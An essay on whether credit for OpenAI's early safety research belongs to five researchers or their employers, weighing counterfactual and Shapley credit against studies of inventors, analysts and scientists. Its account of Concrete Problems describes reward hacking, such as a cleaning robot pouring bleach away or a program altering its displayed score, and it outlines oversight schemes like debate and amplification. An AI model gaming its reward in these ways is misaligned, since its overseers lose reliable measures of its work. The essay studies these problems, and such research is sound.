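# Credit for OpenAI's early safety research: the researchers or the institution

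## Which researchers, which work and which employers are in question?

AI safety is the study of how to stop AI systems from doing harm their designers didn't intend. Much of the current practice in the field comes from four pieces of work from 2016 to 2018: a list of open research problems, a method for training systems on people's preferences, and two proposals (iterated amplification and debate) for supervising systems whose work is too hard for a person to check alone. People often credit all four to OpenAI, the San Francisco company that later made ChatGPT, and associate them with the researchers Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jan Leike and Geoffrey Irving.

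That attribution combines two claims, that five people did certain research and that one organisation employed them. The employer was not always OpenAI. Anyone who wants more research of this kind has to know whether the researchers or the organisation mattered, because backing talented individuals and building an institution are different projects.

OpenAI began on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it aimed to advance "digital intelligence" in whatever way would most benefit humanity, without needing to earn a financial return. Altman, Musk, the investor Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services and several others committed $1 billion, though the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. Ilya Sutskever directed the research and Greg Brockman was chief technology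 officer. The other seven founding members were engineers and machine-learning scientists, and none of the five safety researchers was among them. The founders wrote little about safety in the announcement, but they did warn that human-level AI could do damage as hard to imagine as its benefits if it was built or used wrongly. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the text that day for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. In that copy, OpenAI wanted AI spread as widely "as is possible safely", but the word "safely" is missing from the version now on OpenAI's site.

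Even so, the terms suited a safety researcher. OpenAI strongly encouraged its staff to publish, promised to share any patents and to collaborate with other institutions, and argued that when human-level AI came into reach, the world would need a leading laboratory able to put a good outcome ahead of its own interest. This judgment is inferred from the offer, not from testimony by the people who accepted it, and it fits some of them better than others because they arrived over five years. Amodei came in 2016, Christiano and Irving in 2017, and Olah in 2018. Leike came in 2021, when OpenAI already had a profit-making arm and one of the largest language models in the world. In a 2023 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he stressed computing power, because he thought OpenAI had a comparative advantage in safety strategies that use a great deal of it.

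### The four works

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes five research problems about accidents, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as the running example. The robot might knock over a vase because that way is quicker, or disable its own vision if its reward depends on seeing no mess. It might try out a wet mop on an electrical outlet, or carry habits from the office onto a factory floor where they are dangerous. The fifth problem is scalable oversight. The robot should throw away a sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone, but it cannot ask somebody about every object on the floor. The paper reviews earlier research and suggests experiments, but reports no results of its own. The meaning of "scalable oversight" has since shifted slightly, from supervising a system when human judgements are hard to get often to any method for supervising it on tasks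 that people cannot judge unaided.

A year later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula. In its method, a person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network, called the reward model, learns to predict those picks. The system then learns by trial and error, using the reward model's score in place of a hand-written goal. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. Training a system on human judgements of which of two behaviours or answers is better is called preference learning, and the version that uses a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In 2023 Leike told 80,000 Hours that RLHF was the popular way to get large language models, including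 ChatGPT, to behave as people want.

He also explained there that he did not expect RLHF to be enough, because it depends on a person being able to tell the better answer from the worse, and that ability stays roughly the same while the systems improve. Amplification and debate, both from 2018, are attempts to get around this limit.

Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei described iterated amplification in a paper. In this method, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current model, and combines the replies into an answer. The model then trains on the combined answers until it can produce them directly. The person repeats the process on harder questions, with the improved model as the assistant.

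In a paper, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, which replaces the assistants with opponents. Two models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, who picks the winner, and both models train to win. The three researchers bet that a judge who could never have found the answer alone can still follow the argument, and that honesty is the winning strategy because the other side can point out a lie. Irving has since become more doubtful. He told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that no current method of scalable oversight, including debate, has been proven to keep working as models grow stronger.

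### The five careers

The first table gives each researcher's employers. The entries for Christiano, Irving and Leike stop at the latest dated evidence from 2026.

| Researcher | Before OpenAI | At OpenAI | After OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Google Brain | 2016–2020 | Co-founded Anthropic in 2021; its chief executive in 2026 |
| Chris Olah | Google Brain | 2018–2020 | Co-founded Anthropic in 2021 |
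| Paul Christiano | University of California, Berkeley (doctorate, 2017) | 2017–2021 | Founded the Alignment Research Center and still heads it (November 2026); adviser to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation; on the OpenAI Foundation's board since September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google Brain | 2017 to about 2019 | DeepMind; UK AI Security Institute; co-founded Resolution in 2026 |
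| Jan Leike | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford; DeepMind until 2021 | 2021 to May 2024 | Anthropic (still there in January 2026) |

Google Brain and DeepMind were then separate AI laboratories with the same parent company. Irving is chief scientist at Resolution, a new non-profit that researches how to align AI systems more capable than people. Scalable oversight is one of its first research areas. The source for Leike's current post is The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*, a news item about a former OpenAI colleague who was moving to Anthropic to work under him.

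Christiano's position is unusual because he has returned to OpenAI, but not as an employee. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security. He is keeping his government role, in which he will recuse himself from anything to do with OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices. His appointment still gives one of the main witnesses to OpenAI's early research a formal tie to OpenAI, while three of the other four have built or joined its closest competitor.

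A second table organizes the same careers by publication. For the 2016 and 2017 publications, it uses the affiliations the authors listed. For the two 2018 papers, it shows where Christiano, Irving and Amodei worked that year.

| Work | Authors among the five | Other authors |
|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) | Amodei and Olah, Google Brain; Christiano, Berkeley | Dan Mané, Google Brain; Jacob Steinhardt, Stanford; John Schulman, OpenAI |
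| Preference paper (2017) | Christiano and Amodei, OpenAI; Leike, DeepMind | Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, DeepMind; Tom Brown, no employer printed |
| Amplification (2018) | Christiano and Amodei, OpenAI | Buck Shlegeris |
| Debate (2018) | Irving, Christiano and Amodei, OpenAI | None |

The usual list mixes different cases. A group centred on Google Brain wrote *Concrete Problems*, and Schulman, one of OpenAI's founding members, was the only one of the six authors from OpenAI. The preference paper was a joint project, and DeepMind's authors outnumbered OpenAI's three to two. Only amplification and debate look like OpenAI work in the ordinary sense.

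Olah and Leike wrote none of the four works while employed by OpenAI. Olah contributed to one while at Google Brain, and his own subject is interpretability, research into what the internal parts of a neural network represent and compute. Leike was a DeepMind researcher throughout the period. ML Anthology's page *Leike, Jan* lists a 2018 sequel to the preference paper, on Atari games, with Irving and Amodei among the co-authors, so he was working with OpenAI researchers three years before he joined the company. Christiano and Amodei are authors of all four works, which makes them a more consistent link across the set than any employer. This is weaker evidence for crediting the researchers than it first appears, because three of the four works date from their time at OpenAI.

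Short biographies do little to settle who invented RLHF, or where. Patel (2026) wrote in the introduction to his podcast interview, *Paul Christiano*, that Christiano "invented RLHF" at OpenAI, then told listeners a moment later that Christiano had helped invent it. According to METR's *Paul Christiano*, a profile from a non-profit that Christiano used to advise, he led the research for the 2017 paper. Leike writes on his personal site that he "prototyped" RLHF at DeepMind. These accounts can all be true if several people at two companies developed RLHF, but readers who saw only one would credit a different person or company depending on which they read.

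Job titles have the same weakness. The OpenAI Foundation says Christiano "led alignment research at OpenAI" from 2017 to 2021. Daniel Filan, introducing him on a podcast soon after Christiano left OpenAI, said he had gone there to do research and had "eventually" run its language-model alignment team. Filan's version is closer to the order of events, because Irving built up that team and Christiano took it over when Irving left for DeepMind.

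### Three possible answers

There are three serious answers to how much of this research would exist if OpenAI had never been founded, and the answer need not be the same for all four works.

The first argument for crediting the researchers is that they would have done the work anywhere. Christiano first published on training systems from human evaluations in 2015, two years before he joined OpenAI. Irving told 80,000 Hours that when he arrived in 2017, Christiano was already writing down schemes that used language and reasoning to break problems into parts. Amodei and Olah wrote *Concrete Problems* without an OpenAI contract, and Leike worked on preference learning without one. Since leaving OpenAI, Irving has continued working on scalable oversight at three other employers.

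On this view, another laboratory would gladly have paid these researchers' salaries if OpenAI had not. The view requires only that each researcher could realistically have worked somewhere else that would have let him pursue the same ideas, not that the same papers would have come out in the same months. The alternatives are unusually easy to name, because Google Brain had already employed three of the five researchers, and DeepMind employed Leike before he joined OpenAI and Irving after he left.

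The case for crediting the institution starts with a failed experiment. In the summer of 2017, Irving said in the same interview, Christiano and Alec Radford, who was building language models at OpenAI, tried to apply RLHF to language and could not get it to work. Christiano had the idea, the skill and the desire to do it, but he lacked a good enough language model, which colleagues at OpenAI were building. Leike said in his 2023 interview that many simple ideas in the past decade of deep learning had worked very well once somebody applied enough computing power to them, and that he expected the same to hold, to some extent, for safety research. If he is right, a researcher with the correct idea but no access to large models can write about it but cannot show that it works.

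OpenAI provided more than machines. It was the first employer to put Christiano, Irving and Amodei in one place, and within about a year of Irving's arrival they had together produced amplification and debate. Irving could also hire, and he brought in Beth Barnes, who ran experiments in which people argued both sides of physics problems before a judge. Those experiments uncovered a flaw in debate that still has no good solution. The researchers were just as gifted in 2015, when they worked in different places, but they had not produced any of this. A defender of the institution would say that OpenAI contributed by recruiting them, introducing them to each other and giving them a budget, and that a list of authors hides this contribution.

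A third answer gives both the researchers and the institution less credit, because others were already working on similar ideas. Christiano and colleagues cited ten earlier papers, the oldest from 2011, on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings. They wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as work by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking people for comparisons closely followed Wilson and colleagues, also from 2012. They described their contribution as scaling human feedback up to modern deep networks and to much more complex behaviour than anyone had before, and they placed it within a recent trend of scaling up related methods such as imitation learning. Irving named Google Brain and, to a lesser degree, DeepMind as exploring language models alongside OpenAI. He said "It was not that complicated" of his own early conviction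 that language models plus reinforcement learning would go all the way to superintelligence.

If that is right, the contribution of the five researchers and OpenAI was to produce results earlier than others would have. That can still be worth a lot, but its value depends on whether the wait would have been six months or six years. The best evidence would be independent rediscovery, meaning the same result from people with no shared staff, funding or advice, and it is scarce in this field. DeepMind's later work on preferences isn't independent, because Leike was in the project from the beginning and Irving later joined DeepMind. Anthropic's isn't either, because Amodei runs the company.

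## How can credit be divided between a researcher and an employer?

People who argue over credit for this research often imagine different alternative histories, and they seldom say which one they mean. In one, OpenAI never exists. Christiano, Irving and the others take jobs at Google Brain, DeepMind or a university, and everything else OpenAI did is gone too, including its language models and the competition it gave other laboratories. In another, OpenAI exists but the five researchers never go into AI safety, so the company hires the next people on its list. In a third, only one researcher takes a different job. For example, Irving stays at Google Brain in 2017 and OpenAI hires somebody else.

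One way to estimate what OpenAI added is to imagine the work without it, and the same test can be applied to the researchers. Imagining a researcher at another employer instead tests how much the researcher and OpenAI gained from working together, but not what either contributed, because both still exist. Christiano had published on learning from human evaluations before he joined OpenAI, which is good evidence that some of the work would exist without the company. It is not evidence of how OpenAI would have done without him. Whether OpenAI could have hired somebody else bears only on how replaceable he was. Some of the work could have existed without OpenAI even if Christiano was replaceable, so two people can agree on the facts and still disagree about credit.

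The usual measure for all three cases is the counterfactual contribution, which *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019), an essay on how to share out credit, defines as the value of the world minus its value without a given person or institution. The second value is the difficult one, because another person or organisation would have filled the gap. OpenAI would have hired another researcher in Christiano's place, and Christiano would have taken his outside option, the place where he could realistically have worked instead. The researcher OpenAI hired would also have left some other job undone, and nobody follows this chain of replacements to its end, as a complete account would require.

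When the replacement would have reached the same result later, the contribution is the time saved. If having a result is worth 10 units a year (an invented figure) and the next group would have had it two years later, the first group contributed 20 units, however famous the result became. The value of a year can also vary. A year without a way to train models on human preferences does little harm when nobody has a model worth training, and much more when companies are about to release one to the public. The dispute over whether RLHF was inevitable is mostly about how long such a gap would have lasted and when it would have occurred.

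### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the five researchers and OpenAI together produced research worth 100 units. Suppose also that the researchers would have produced 60 units elsewhere if OpenAI had never existed, and that OpenAI would have produced 20 with other researchers in their place. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Without OpenAI, the world would lose 40 of the 100 units, so OpenAI's counterfactual contribution is 40. Without the researchers, it would lose 80, so theirs is 80. These contributions sum to 120 because 20 units are counted twice. Working apart, the researchers would have produced 60 units and OpenAI 20. The remaining 20 exist only because the two worked together, so they would have been lost if either had been absent.

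The Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory, removes the double count by averaging what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. If the researchers join first, they add 60 and OpenAI then adds 40. If OpenAI joins first, it adds 20 and the researchers then add 80. The averages are 70 for the researchers and 30 for OpenAI, which total 100. Each side gets credit for what it could have done alone, plus half of the 20 that required both.

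Now change one number. Let the researchers produce 90 elsewhere, because Google Brain, for example, would have given them nearly everything they needed.

| | Researchers would produce 60 elsewhere | Researchers would produce 90 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' counterfactual contribution | 80 | 80 |
| OpenAI's counterfactual contribution | 40 | 10 |
| Sum of the two | 120 | 90 |
| Researchers' Shapley value | 70 | 85 |
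| OpenAI's Shapley value | 30 | 15 |

OpenAI's Shapley value halves and its counterfactual contribution falls by three quarters because the researchers would have produced more elsewhere, even though what everyone actually did is unchanged. The researchers' own counterfactual contribution stays the same, because it depends only on how well OpenAI would have done with substitutes. If OpenAI would have produced 60 with substitutes, and the researchers would have produced 60 elsewhere, the Shapley split would be 50 and 50. So a biography that shows how good Christiano's other offers were can lower OpenAI's counterfactual contribution without raising his.

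If the researchers had worked elsewhere, the total would depend on how much their work overlapped with OpenAI's. With OpenAI and its substitutes producing 20 and the researchers producing 60, the world gets 80 if nothing overlaps, and 60 if OpenAI only duplicates part of what the researchers do. Together they produced 100, so bringing them together was worth between 20 and 40 units. If the researchers would have produced 90 elsewhere, it was worth between minus 10 and plus 10. The researchers could therefore have made the world slightly worse off by joining OpenAI, even though they and the company each made a positive contribution by every measure in the table.

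The example also counts only value beyond what the rest of the field would have produced in the same years. If people with no connection to OpenAI or the five would have done half of the work anyway, there are 50 units to divide instead of 100.

### Objections to the two measures

An obvious objection to counterfactual contributions is that they don't always sum to the total value. Their sum can exceed it, as in the example, or be zero. Sempere illustrates the second case with calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at roughly the same time. If either man had not existed, the other would still have invented it, so each has a counterfactual contribution of zero, even though calculus is enormously valuable. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

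A more practical complaint is that counterfactual credit can give people bad incentives. Sempere imagines twenty people who can each either be an indispensable part of one project worth 100 or do a project alone worth 10. Anyone who maximises their counterfactual contribution joins the big project, because it would produce nothing without them. Together they produce 100, when they could have produced 200 by working separately. Each person's Shapley value in the big project is only 5, so people who maximised that would work alone and produce 10 each. But this problem arises only when people decide separately. If the twenty compare the two totals together, ordinary counterfactual reasoning also leads them to choose the separate projects.

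Côté and Steuwer (2022) argue in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* that the methods effective altruists use to assess charities rest on an empirical assumption about the size of benefits that is false in many contexts, a problem they call marginalism. There is some reason to have the same worry about research teams, because their output needn't fall smoothly as people leave. Removing one author might make no difference to a paper, or it might mean that the paper never appears, and an average over such cases may not describe any of them.

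The Shapley value also has problems, the worst being that the result depends on who counts as a party. If a project needs one researcher and one employer, each gets half the credit. If the company that rents out the computers is counted as a third indispensable party, the researcher's share drops to a third, even though the research hasn't changed. Sempere found the same problem in a hypothetical vaccination drive in India. A charity that sent out reminders got credit for 250,000 vaccinations when the government counted as one agent, but only about 45,000 when Sempere split the government into ten necessary agencies. Nobody has a principled way to decide whether OpenAI is one party or several, or whether the name "OpenAI" partly refers to its safety researchers.

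It also requires far more guesswork than estimating a counterfactual contribution, which is already hard but involves only one imagined scenario per claim. With five researchers and one company, there are 64 possible combinations, from nobody to everybody, and the calculation needs a value for each. At most one of those combinations actually occurred, so the values of the rest have to be guessed.

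The Shapley value also ignores the order in which contributors arrive. Sempere regards this as a virtue, since otherwise a donor could wait until everyone else had paid and claim the whole result. But OpenAI existed before any of the five joined it, and averaging over orders of arrival that were no longer possible would not have helped someone choosing between job offers in 2017. In the invented example, the relevant difference for that choice was between the world getting 100 units and getting somewhere between 60 and 80. The counterfactual comparison is therefore better for making decisions, provided that nobody adds up the results afterwards. The Shapley value suits dividing praise for a fixed total in retrospect, which is closer to what people mean when they ask who deserves credit. Sempere, who admits to enthusiasm "on the verge of partisanship", would use it for decisions as well.

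Under either measure, the split depends heavily on which side is scarcer. Sempere gives the example of an organisation with one post, worth 100 if filled, and three equally qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. The organisation gets credit for 75 and each applicant for about 8. If one researcher instead has three equally good employers bidding, the same arithmetic gives the researcher 75 and each employer about 8. The five had several possible employers, so the second case looks closer to the truth. But it applies only if those employers were equally good for this particular work, and salary offers can't establish that.

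### When inventors and researchers change employers

Economists have tried to estimate real versions of these numbers by following people who change employers. The largest study is *Are Inventors or Firms the Engines of Innovation?* by Bhaskarabhatla, Cabral and colleagues (2021), who used 37 years of US patents to examine whether inventors or their firms explain why some people invent more than others. According to NYU Stern, where two of the four economists work, the data cover more than 700,000 inventors in 2,500 listed companies.

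*Human Capital, Firm Capabilities, and Innovation*, an earlier draft by Bhaskarabhatla, Hegde and Peeters (2017), explains the method with three inventors. Inventor A has two patents at firm X, and inventor C has three at firm Y. Inventor B produces four at X, then moves to Y and produces six. Because B is the same person at both firms, the method attributes the two extra patents to Y. Subtracting two from C's three patents leaves C with a contribution of one, compared with two for A and four for B, so C's lead over A came from the employer. When enough movers link enough firms, the same subtraction works for people who never move.

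In a draft of their paper, Bhaskarabhatla and colleagues found that differences between inventors explained 23 to 29 per cent of the variance in output, and differences between firms 3 to 5 per cent. They concluded that inventors' own abilities matter 4 to 5 times as much as firms' capabilities, and raised that ratio to between 5 and 10 in the published paper. In the draft, the ratio was about 17 in computing and information technology, but 6 in chemicals, drugs and medical instruments, where people depend more on a particular laboratory and its equipment.

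This evidence supports crediting OpenAI's researchers less strongly than the headline ratio suggests. Even at the top of both ranges in the draft, about two thirds of the variance comes from other sources. A share of variance also measures only differences, so if every firm gave its inventors an equally good laboratory, laboratories would explain none of the variance even though no one could work without one. The economists also estimated the firm's effect after controlling for its age, size, stock of patents and research spending. The case for crediting OpenAI rests heavily on its money and computers, and those controls would already have accounted for part of their contribution.

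The method used for A, B and C adds a person's contribution to a firm's, so Firm Y adds two patents to anybody who works there. It can't account for the 20 extra units in the invented example, which came from a particular combination of the two. It also assumes that each firm's contribution stays constant over the period studied, but OpenAI's language models improved a great deal between 2017, when Christiano and Radford failed to train one on human feedback, and 2020. People also don't move between firms at random. According to the draft, less able inventors were more likely to move, and highly able ones tended to go to firms that employed other able inventors but had weak capabilities of their own. The economists say they can't tell in advance which way such choices bias the results.

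That last pattern resembles OpenAI in its early years, when it offered strong colleagues but had built up little else. It suggests that when a firm's main asset is its staff, a table that separates "people" from "firm" will list much of what the firm offers a newcomer under "people."

A study of stock analysts found almost the opposite. Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004), in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, followed 1,052 analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. They defined stars as analysts whom the magazine *Institutional Investor* ranked among the best in an industry, based on votes by professional money managers. Analysts suit such a study because those who change banks usually stay in New York, cover the same industry and keep the same clients, so little changes except the employer. Of the study's interviewees on Wall Street, 85 per cent believed that an analyst's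 performance didn't depend on the bank.

In the year after a move, 46 per cent of the analysts did poorly. Performance fell by about 20 per cent on average and had not recovered five years later. One analyst who had left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days trying to get information that his old assistant would have found in under an hour.

How much analysts' performance fell after they changed banks depended on where they went. It fell most for those who moved from one of the six biggest banks to a smaller one. Those who moved between similar banks did worse for two years, then did as well as colleagues who had stayed. Those who moved to a bigger bank often had no decline, but they didn't improve either. A later paper, *Can They Take It With Them?*, adds that analysts who moved with other members of their team had no significant decline in either the short or the long term.

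Luck may explain some of the fall in performance. An analyst becomes a star by having an exceptional year, and an ordinary year tends to follow whether or not he moves. The comparison with analysts who stayed partly accounts for this, and the differences between moving to a stronger firm and moving to a weaker one are hard to explain by luck alone. The ranking itself is more doubtful, because it scores accessibility and service as well as the quality of the analysis, and a large bank can help with all three. Groysberg and colleagues also warn against generalising too far from one profession. A researcher could write down the idea of debate without the kind of support that a bank's sales force gives an analyst. Testing an idea on a large language model is more like the analyst's job, because the researcher depends on tools that colleagues built and that he can't take with him.

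The patent evidence conflicts less with the analyst evidence than it seems to. The patent evidence shows that able people stay able after a move. The analyst evidence shows that they can still perform worse, depending on what they leave behind and whether their colleagues come too. For the five researchers, the question is therefore less how talented they were than how specific each piece of work was to OpenAI. This is also a reason not to treat all their later jobs alike. Amodei and Olah's move to Anthropic, for instance, is closer to moving with a team than to moving alone.

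Academic research is more like AI research than banking is. *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023) summarises a study in which Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked why scientists at prestigious American universities publish more. They compared 778 mid-career academics in matched pairs, where one had moved to a place with more available labour and the other to a place with less. They also had publication records for 78,000 academics in 25 disciplines. They attributed the advantage of prestigious universities to funded labour, because more paid researchers meant larger groups, and larger groups published more.

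If that finding carries over, an employer's contribution can be quite mundane, and Irving's ability to hire Beth Barnes would be a typical example. But the finding concerns how much academics publish, and the arguments about OpenAI aren't about the number of papers. A budget for assistants is also the easiest thing for a rival laboratory to match, and Google had plenty of money to do so.

The same review describes work by Way and colleagues on 2,453 computer science academics and 200,000 publications. They found that careers vary so much that the average path gives an inaccurate picture of individual productivity. Dividing credit by an average ratio carries the same risk. A ratio drawn from hundreds of thousands of inventors is a reasonable starting guess for a sixth researcher about whom nothing is known, but for Christiano or Irving, a dated draft or a failed experiment is better evidence.

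### When a leading scientist disappears

Studies of people who change jobs can't show what happens when someone leaves the field altogether, because movers keep working. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied such losses by starting with 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States and identifying 112 who had died suddenly while still active in research. They then followed 5,267 of the dead scientists' co-authors and matched nearly all of them with similar scientists whose eminent collaborators had not died. Sudden deaths are useful here because, unlike job moves, they aren't career decisions.

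The co-authors' output, weighted by journal standing, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and didn't recover. The effect built up slowly and became statistically clear only three or four years after the death. Azoulay and colleagues point out that a scientist's last ideas take time to use up, and that a typical research grant lasts three to five years.

They also tested why output fell. It fell most among co-authors who worked on the same topics as the star, and physical closeness mattered less. Losing a star with good connections to the main funding agency did not hurt co-authors more, which is evidence against the idea that stars mattered because they gave co-authors access to funding. *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity* (Si and Wang, 2026) finds a similar pattern using a new measure based on publications and citations. High-quality output fell significantly only among collaborators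 who were intellectually close to the scientist who died.

The loss of 5 to 8 per cent is small partly because it is an average over mostly dormant relationships. The typical co-author had last published with the star about nine years earlier. The figure also leaves out the star's own work, which is the larger part of what the world loses. Christiano, Irving and Amodei were writing papers together at the time, in a field with few people, so the effect of any one of them on the other two was probably well above the average for medical schools. However, if shared ideas matter more than a shared building, as the result on distance suggests, some of that effect might have survived their working at separate laboratories. About 12 per cent of the collaborations in the study were between people at the same institution when the star died.

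A star scientist's absence can also help other researchers enter a field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied fields after the early death of an eminent life scientist. The star's collaborators published less in the field, but everyone else published markedly more. The newcomers drew on different earlier work, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the field's leader while the leader was alive.

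This complicates the idea of a replacement, which so far has meant somebody who does the same work less well or later. Without Christiano, there might have been no amplification, but something else in its place that was worse or better. How quickly a field fills a gap must also depend on how many people work on related problems. The life sciences have a great many, funded by an agency with a budget of $29.5 billion in 2008. Few people worked on AI safety in 2016, so a gap there could have lasted longer, although machine learning had far more researchers, any of whom could have filled it if the problem had interested them.

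None of this covers the disappearance of an employer. The closest case in the sources on mobility is an anecdote from Groysberg and colleagues about Drexel Burnham Lambert, an investment bank that collapsed in February 1990. The head of one of its departments took 70 professionals with him to County NatWest, a British-owned firm that wanted to grow. In less than two years most of the stars had left, because they could not rebuild what they had at Drexel. A single case is weak evidence, and it fits poorly with the finding that analysts who move with their teams do well. It does show that moving a group together to a willing employer isn't always enough to recreate what they had before.

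In the 1960s, the sociologist Robert K. Merton made a more general version of the argument that the results were coming anyway. He argued that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science, and that a discovery made by only one person is the exception that needs explaining. He still had a place for genius, because he thought a great scientist makes alone a whole series of discoveries that many others would have made separately. As a hypothesis, this fits the five rather well. It would mean that each paper sped up research modestly, and that a person with several such papers made a large total contribution, because replacing that person would take several people.

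The hypothesis is difficult to test on AI safety. Scientists who learn that a rival has finished usually drop the project, so the published record contains fewer duplicate discoveries than it otherwise would. In a small field, researchers also talk early and may decide to cooperate. OpenAI and DeepMind might have published competing papers on learning from human preferences in 2017, but they published one together, so nobody can know how long either laboratory would have taken alone.

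## Was Concrete Problems OpenAI's work, and where else could its authors have worked?

*Concrete Problems* is the easiest of the four works to assign, because OpenAI itself credited Google. On the day the paper appeared, Christiano and Greg Brockman described it in an OpenAI blog post, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), as a "paper led by Google Brain researchers", with OpenAI among the co-authors. A day later, Olah (2016) announced it for Google in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* as a collaboration among scientists at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. People who knew the field also credited Google. Krakovna (2016), who had commented on a draft, titled her post *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, and Holden Karnofsky (2016), who ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, credited Google Research.

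The trade press was less careful. Dice, a technology-jobs site, called the paper "the next OpenAI initiative" in *Breaking Down Problems with A.I. Safety* (2016) and presented the Google Brain researchers as colleagues who had joined in. eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* called Christiano an OpenAI researcher, although the paper lists him at Berkeley. eWeek was partly right. According to the acknowledgements, a Future of Life Institute grant supported Christiano, and he did a minority of his work as a contractor for Theiss Research and at OpenAI. OpenAI's direct share of the paper was therefore Schulman's time and some part of that minority of Christiano's work.

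Amodei's change of job made the mistake easy to repeat. He had moved to OpenAI by the end of August, about ten weeks after publication. In 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), the host introduced him as a research scientist at OpenAI and, a few sentences later, as co-lead author of *Concrete Problems*. Both statements were true, but a listener who didn't know the dates would naturally assume he wrote the paper at OpenAI.

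Concrete Problems also thanks Geoffrey Irving for discussions in its acknowledgements. Irving worked at Google Brain before OpenAI, and he was already talking about safety with some of this group a year before he joined the company, so OpenAI can't take all the credit for bringing them together for the later papers.

### What the paper asked for

The idea came out of Amodei's earlier jobs, according to his account in Conn (2016), *Transcript*. While working on speech recognition at the Chinese search company Baidu, he noticed that a system could be almost as good as a person on clean, unaccented speech but terrible on noisy or accented speech. At Google he saw the company's photo software label people of colour as gorillas. He then read the machine-learning research on such failures and found it scattered across largely unrelated specialities, with much of it several years old.

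He had also read Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned from outside machine learning about AI smarter than humans. He found them thought-provoking but wanted to stick to systems that people were already building or soon would be. The paper was meant to fill the gap between those two bodies of writing by reviewing the old work and setting an agenda for new work.

Amodei and colleagues sorted their five problems by where the designer goes wrong. In the first two, the designer has written down the wrong goal. If a robot is rewarded only for moving a box, its reward doesn't depend on anything else in the room, so it causes side effects. The designer could penalise every change from the room's starting state, but then the robot would also try to stop changes that other people make. A better penalty would compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing,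 but "nothing" is hard to define for a robot already carrying something heavy.

Reward hacking is the other way to get the goal wrong. Researchers once used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by trial and selection, to produce a circuit that would keep time. They got a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Amodei and colleagues argued that such cases have common causes. One is that a measure can track the real goal until a system starts to optimise the measure. For example, the amount of bleach an office robot uses might be a fair guide to how much it cleans, but a robot rewarded for using bleach might pour it down the drain.

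Scalable oversight deals with goals that are right but impractical to check often. The main example is a system that is shown its reward in only a small fraction of its attempts but has to do well in all of them. A program learning an Atari game might get the true score a handful of times and otherwise rely on the number on the screen. This works unless the program finds a way to change the displayed number without changing the true score.

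The last two problems arise even when the goal is right, because the system has to learn. Engineers can make exploration safe for a robot helicopter by programming it to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This is enough when there are only a few ways to crash and the engineers know them all, but nobody could list every way to damage a power grid. Robustness to distributional shift was the problem Amodei had met at Baidu. It is dangerous because a speech recogniser often stays highly confident while it fails, so neither the system nor its users detect the error.

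Concrete Problems suggests small experiments. In one, a simulated agent pushes a block past randomly placed vases. Another tests whether a system can learn to balance a pole when it receives its reward in only 10 per cent of attempts. A third trains a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and tests whether it can detect when it is likely to be wrong about accented speech. A graduate student could probably have run the first versions of them all on university computers.

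The usual argument for crediting OpenAI, that safety research needs large models and a lot of computing, doesn't apply to Concrete Problems, which needed people who knew the literature and had time to write. In the invented example with 100 units of research, these researchers would have produced close to the full 100 without OpenAI.

Among its suggestions for scalable oversight, Concrete Problems proposes training a model to predict the reward from a limited number of examples, and it cites earlier work that had done this with direct human feedback. The surrounding discussion draws heavily on an informal essay by Christiano. This sketch of reward learning appeared in a paper led from Google Brain a year before the preference paper, the next work in the series.

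### Would another agenda have taken its place?

It is less clear that the field needed these six people. OpenAI conceded in its own post that many of the problems were not new, and "Concrete Problems" openly acknowledges earlier work. More than twenty years earlier, an article had proposed that researchers find a formal version of Isaac Asimov's rule that robots must not harm humans. In 2015 about 8,600 people signed an open letter on making AI robust and beneficial. A set of research priorities from the same year also covered accidents, though more briefly and alongside several other topics. Steinhardt and Christiano had both written informally about safety, and Amodei and colleagues credit those essays with inspiring parts of the paper.

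Two institutes had also worked on overlapping questions for years. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, studied how AI systems might learn and carry out human preferences. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, had studied several of the same problems, including systems that tamper with their own reward. Amodei and colleagues, however, thought MIRI's approach was more philosophical than theirs.

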